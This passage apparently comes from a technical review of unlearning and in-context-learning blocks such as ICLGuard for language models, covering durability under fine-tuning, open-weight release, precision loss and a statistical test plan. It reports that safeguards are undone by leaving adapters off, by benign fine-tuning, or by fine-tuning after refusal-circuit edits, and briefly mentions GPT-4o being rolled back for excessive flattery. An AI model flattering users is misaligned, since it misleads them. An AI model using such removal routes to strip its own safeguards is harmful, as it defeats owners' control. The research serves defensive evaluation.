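Unlearning can also have the unwanted side effect of stopping a model from using information in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) considers an owner who must delete a customer's personal records from a model but still wants the model to answer questions about them when that customer pastes them into a prompt. The researchers used six unlearning methods to make two models forget facts about fictitious authors, then asked about those facts with and without a passage stating the answer.

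The methods often blocked both uses. On Gemma-2B, they lowered the quality of answers based on the passage by 15.5% to 100%. According to one passage, an author grew up in Karachi, but the model answered Tokyo.

Peng and colleagues repaired most of this damage by adding a term to the training loss. For a question *q* and a passage *c*, it measures how far the model in training has moved from the original:

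$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid q, c)\ \|\ P(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, that a language model judge gave the answers. RMU pushes hidden states in a random direction, UNDIAL trains on edited targets, and NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to produce other answers instead of the unwanted ones.

| Model and method | From memory | From passage | From memory, with added term | From passage, with added term |
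|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The added term cost little forgetting, although with NPO the models remembered slightly more.

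These results show that real methods can suppress a topic so broadly that the model can't even repeat what it has just read. This doesn't contradict Shumailov and colleagues, whose argument concerns ideal removal. O'Brien and colleagues count this failure as a successful defence, while Peng and colleagues set out to repair it, so an owner has to decide which behaviour they want before testing for it.

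The added term keeps the model close to its original behaviour when the prompt supplies the forgotten material, whereas ICLGuard's disable loss moves the model away from that behaviour when the prompt supplies demonstrations. An owner may want both. A company that blocks translation from examples might still want the model to answer questions about a contract that a customer has pasted in English and German. It could add such prompts to the maintenance data, with the original model's predictions as targets. Peng and colleagues' experiments don't show how well this would work for a skill, because their passages stated the answer and the model needed to do little more than copy it.

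### Hosted models and released weights

Si and colleagues assume that users have full access to the model, but their tests only change the prompt. Those tests better fit a hosted model, which the owner runs on its own servers. The owner then decides whether the adapter stays attached, and can retrain the block when a new kind of prompt gets past it, return text without the underlying probabilities, and add a filter such as Key Space Detection.

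A hosted model can also be corrected after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back in 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies or monitor their use.

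ICLGuard is especially weak in this second setting, because anyone who receives the original weights and a separate adapter can run the model unguarded by leaving the adapter off. An owner could merge the adapter into the weights and release only the result, but this helps only if the original weights have never been public, and LLaMA-13B's are already in circulation.

Merging also creates a problem of precision. Developers often release weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Proud and Fram point out that a small change to a weight can disappear when the new value rounds back to the old one. For a weight $w_0$ already stored in this format, that happens when an increase in its size is smaller than

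$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8}$$

For a weight of about 0.0123, the exponent is −7 − 8 = −15 and the limit is about 0.00003, or 0.25 per cent of the weight. In two attempts to remove Perl, the saved 16-bit model showed only between a seventh and a little under half of the effect measured during training. Part of that gap may come from running the calculations at lower precision rather than from storing the weights that way. Either way, an owner who merges an adapter should test the exact file that users will download.

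Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which falls between the two settings. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning undoes its unlearning update, but the owner can apply the same update again afterwards and regain most of the effect. Reattaching an ICLGuard adapter might work similarly, but the adapter was trained for the original weights, so the owner would have to test it again on each customer's version.

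### How long a block survives further training

Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A safeguard in released weights can therefore only make the blocked ability harder to recover. Si and colleagues did not test ICLGuard under further training, but evidence on related methods is discouraging.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when they trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forbidden biology. The filtered models did not regain the knowledge. A user could therefore weaken a block by accident while adapting a model to ordinary work. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also finds that harmless data can bring back what a model has unlearned, and identifies shared syntax as a cause.

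O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a shortage of suitable data may slow down anyone who tries to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They say the datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000. A block on translation lacks this protection because English–German sentence pairs are plentiful and free.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest explanation for poor durability. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only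 model. The same thing happened when the skill was multiplication and division.

Output tests could not have distinguished the two kinds of model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise warns that a low score straight after unlearning may reflect suppression rather than lasting removal. ICLGuard trains a small adapter on output targets and leaves the underlying model frozen, so there is strong reason to expect suppression.

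Lee and colleagues turn their finding into a defence. They first suppress the skill, then train a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model, a process called distillation. A cheaper version only partly erases the old weights:

$$\theta_{new} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{suppressed} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old network to erase. The damaged network is then repaired by training it to imitate the suppressed model. A larger α makes the skill harder to relearn but takes more computing. At its strongest, the method matched the durability of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. The results were worse on Gemma-2-2B, where general exam scores fell by nearly 5% on average, perhaps because the repair used very little data.

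Distillation suits an owner who wants to remove German altogether, but not ICLGuard's narrower goal. If a guarded model still translates on request, a model trained to imitate it would learn to translate too.

Hong and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, for the image classifiers from which ICLGuard takes its basic idea. They tested five methods that make a network work on one collection of images and fail on another. All five worked at first across nine sets of images, although the more complex sets exposed a poor balance between blocking and preservation. The researchers then tried to restore performance on two photograph collections, using a tenth of the training data. An ordinary network scored 65.7% on the forbidden photographs, and guessing gives about 10%. The table shows the highest accuracy on the forbidden photographs after each kind of further training:

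| Method | Before | Permitted images | Forbidden images, labelled | Forbidden images, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

Every method lost most of its effect in at least one column. Even further training on permitted images restored much of the forbidden ability. Training had broken the CUTI-domain network, whose accuracy on permitted images had also fallen to 13%, so its 15.9% is not evidence that the block held. SOPHON was built using simulations of further training on forbidden images, but it still failed that test badly.

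Protection against one form of tampering may not extend to another in language models either. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing questions after someone edits the part of the network that controls refusal. The models mostly kept refusing after such edits, but all three stopped after brief fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that removing abilities after training cannot alone make an open-weight model safe.

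Filtering the training data has held up better, but it offers no guarantee. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which a model contains no information about an excluded dataset and still recovers the corresponding ability in a single training step. How fast a model relearns depends on how its weights respond to training as well as on the information they contain.

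### A test plan for a translation block

A useful test plan compares the guarded and original models on identical prompts. It also needs a baseline score for the blocked task, such as the original model's score when given only an English sentence followed by "Output:", with nothing to suggest German. If demonstrations raise the guarded model's score above this baseline, they are still helping it.

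| Test | Result that counts as success |
|---|---|
| English to German, 16 demonstrations | Score at the floor, and no acceptable translation in 300 outputs |
| The same with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 demonstrations | Score at the floor for every number |
| The same in other templates | Score at the floor in every template |
| Instruction with 16 demonstrations | Score no higher than the original model's with the instruction alone |
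| Instruction without demonstrations | For a block on examples, the original score; for removal of the skill, a score at the floor |
| Conversation, legal and medical text, with demonstrations | Score at the floor in each field |
| German to English | Original score, unless the owner wants to block this direction too |
| English to Dutch and English to French | Original score in both |
| Summaries in English and in German | Original score in both |
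| Classification, with English and with German labels | Loss of less than 5 points |
| Ordinary English and German text | Perplexity within 1% of the original |

Someone who reads German should check the outputs of the first test, because translations can be usable despite a low BLEU score. If none of 300 outputs is acceptable, the true rate of acceptable outputs is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce none with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Each test item should have its own randomly drawn set of demonstrations, because with a single shared set the result may depend on a lucky or unlucky draw. An owner who releases the weights should run the whole plan on the final file, and again after some ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text.

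The number of items needed to detect a 5-point loss depends on how many answers change. Score each item −1 if the guarded model loses a right answer, +1 if it gains one and 0 if nothing changes. If a share *f* of the answers change and the net loss is δ, these scores have a variance of $f - \delta^2$. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the loss if δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

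$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(f - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose that 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Then *f* is 0.15, δ is 0.05, and

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.15 - 0.0025)}{0.0025} \approx 463$$

If 25% of answers change, the owner needs 777 items. Testing the two models on different items would take about 1,090 items for each model, assuming accuracies of 80% and 75%. With the 100 items that Si and colleagues used and 15% of answers changing, the smallest loss the owner could detect with the same reliability is about 10 points.

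The block should pass only if the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes a loss of 5 points, because failing to detect a loss doesn't prove that there is none. If the block does no net harm and changes 15% of answers, it has an 80% chance of passing with 471 items.

Translations and summaries receive graded scores, so *f* does not apply. If *s* is the standard deviation of the change in score from one item to the next, the formula becomes $n = 2.8^2 s^2/\delta^2$. A 5-point loss would be more than a quarter of LLaMA-13B's original translation score, so a margin of 2 points is more sensible. With *s* = 20, detecting a 2-point loss takes 784 sentences, compared with 126 for a 5-point loss. This calculation applies to the average of sentence scores. For BLEU over a whole test set, the owner can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test sentences with replacement and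 recomputing the score.

An 80% chance of passing each test is also too low when a model has to pass several. A model with a harmless block would pass all of six independent tests only 26% of the time. If each test had 1,000 items and 15% of answers changed, it would pass all six about 90% of the time.
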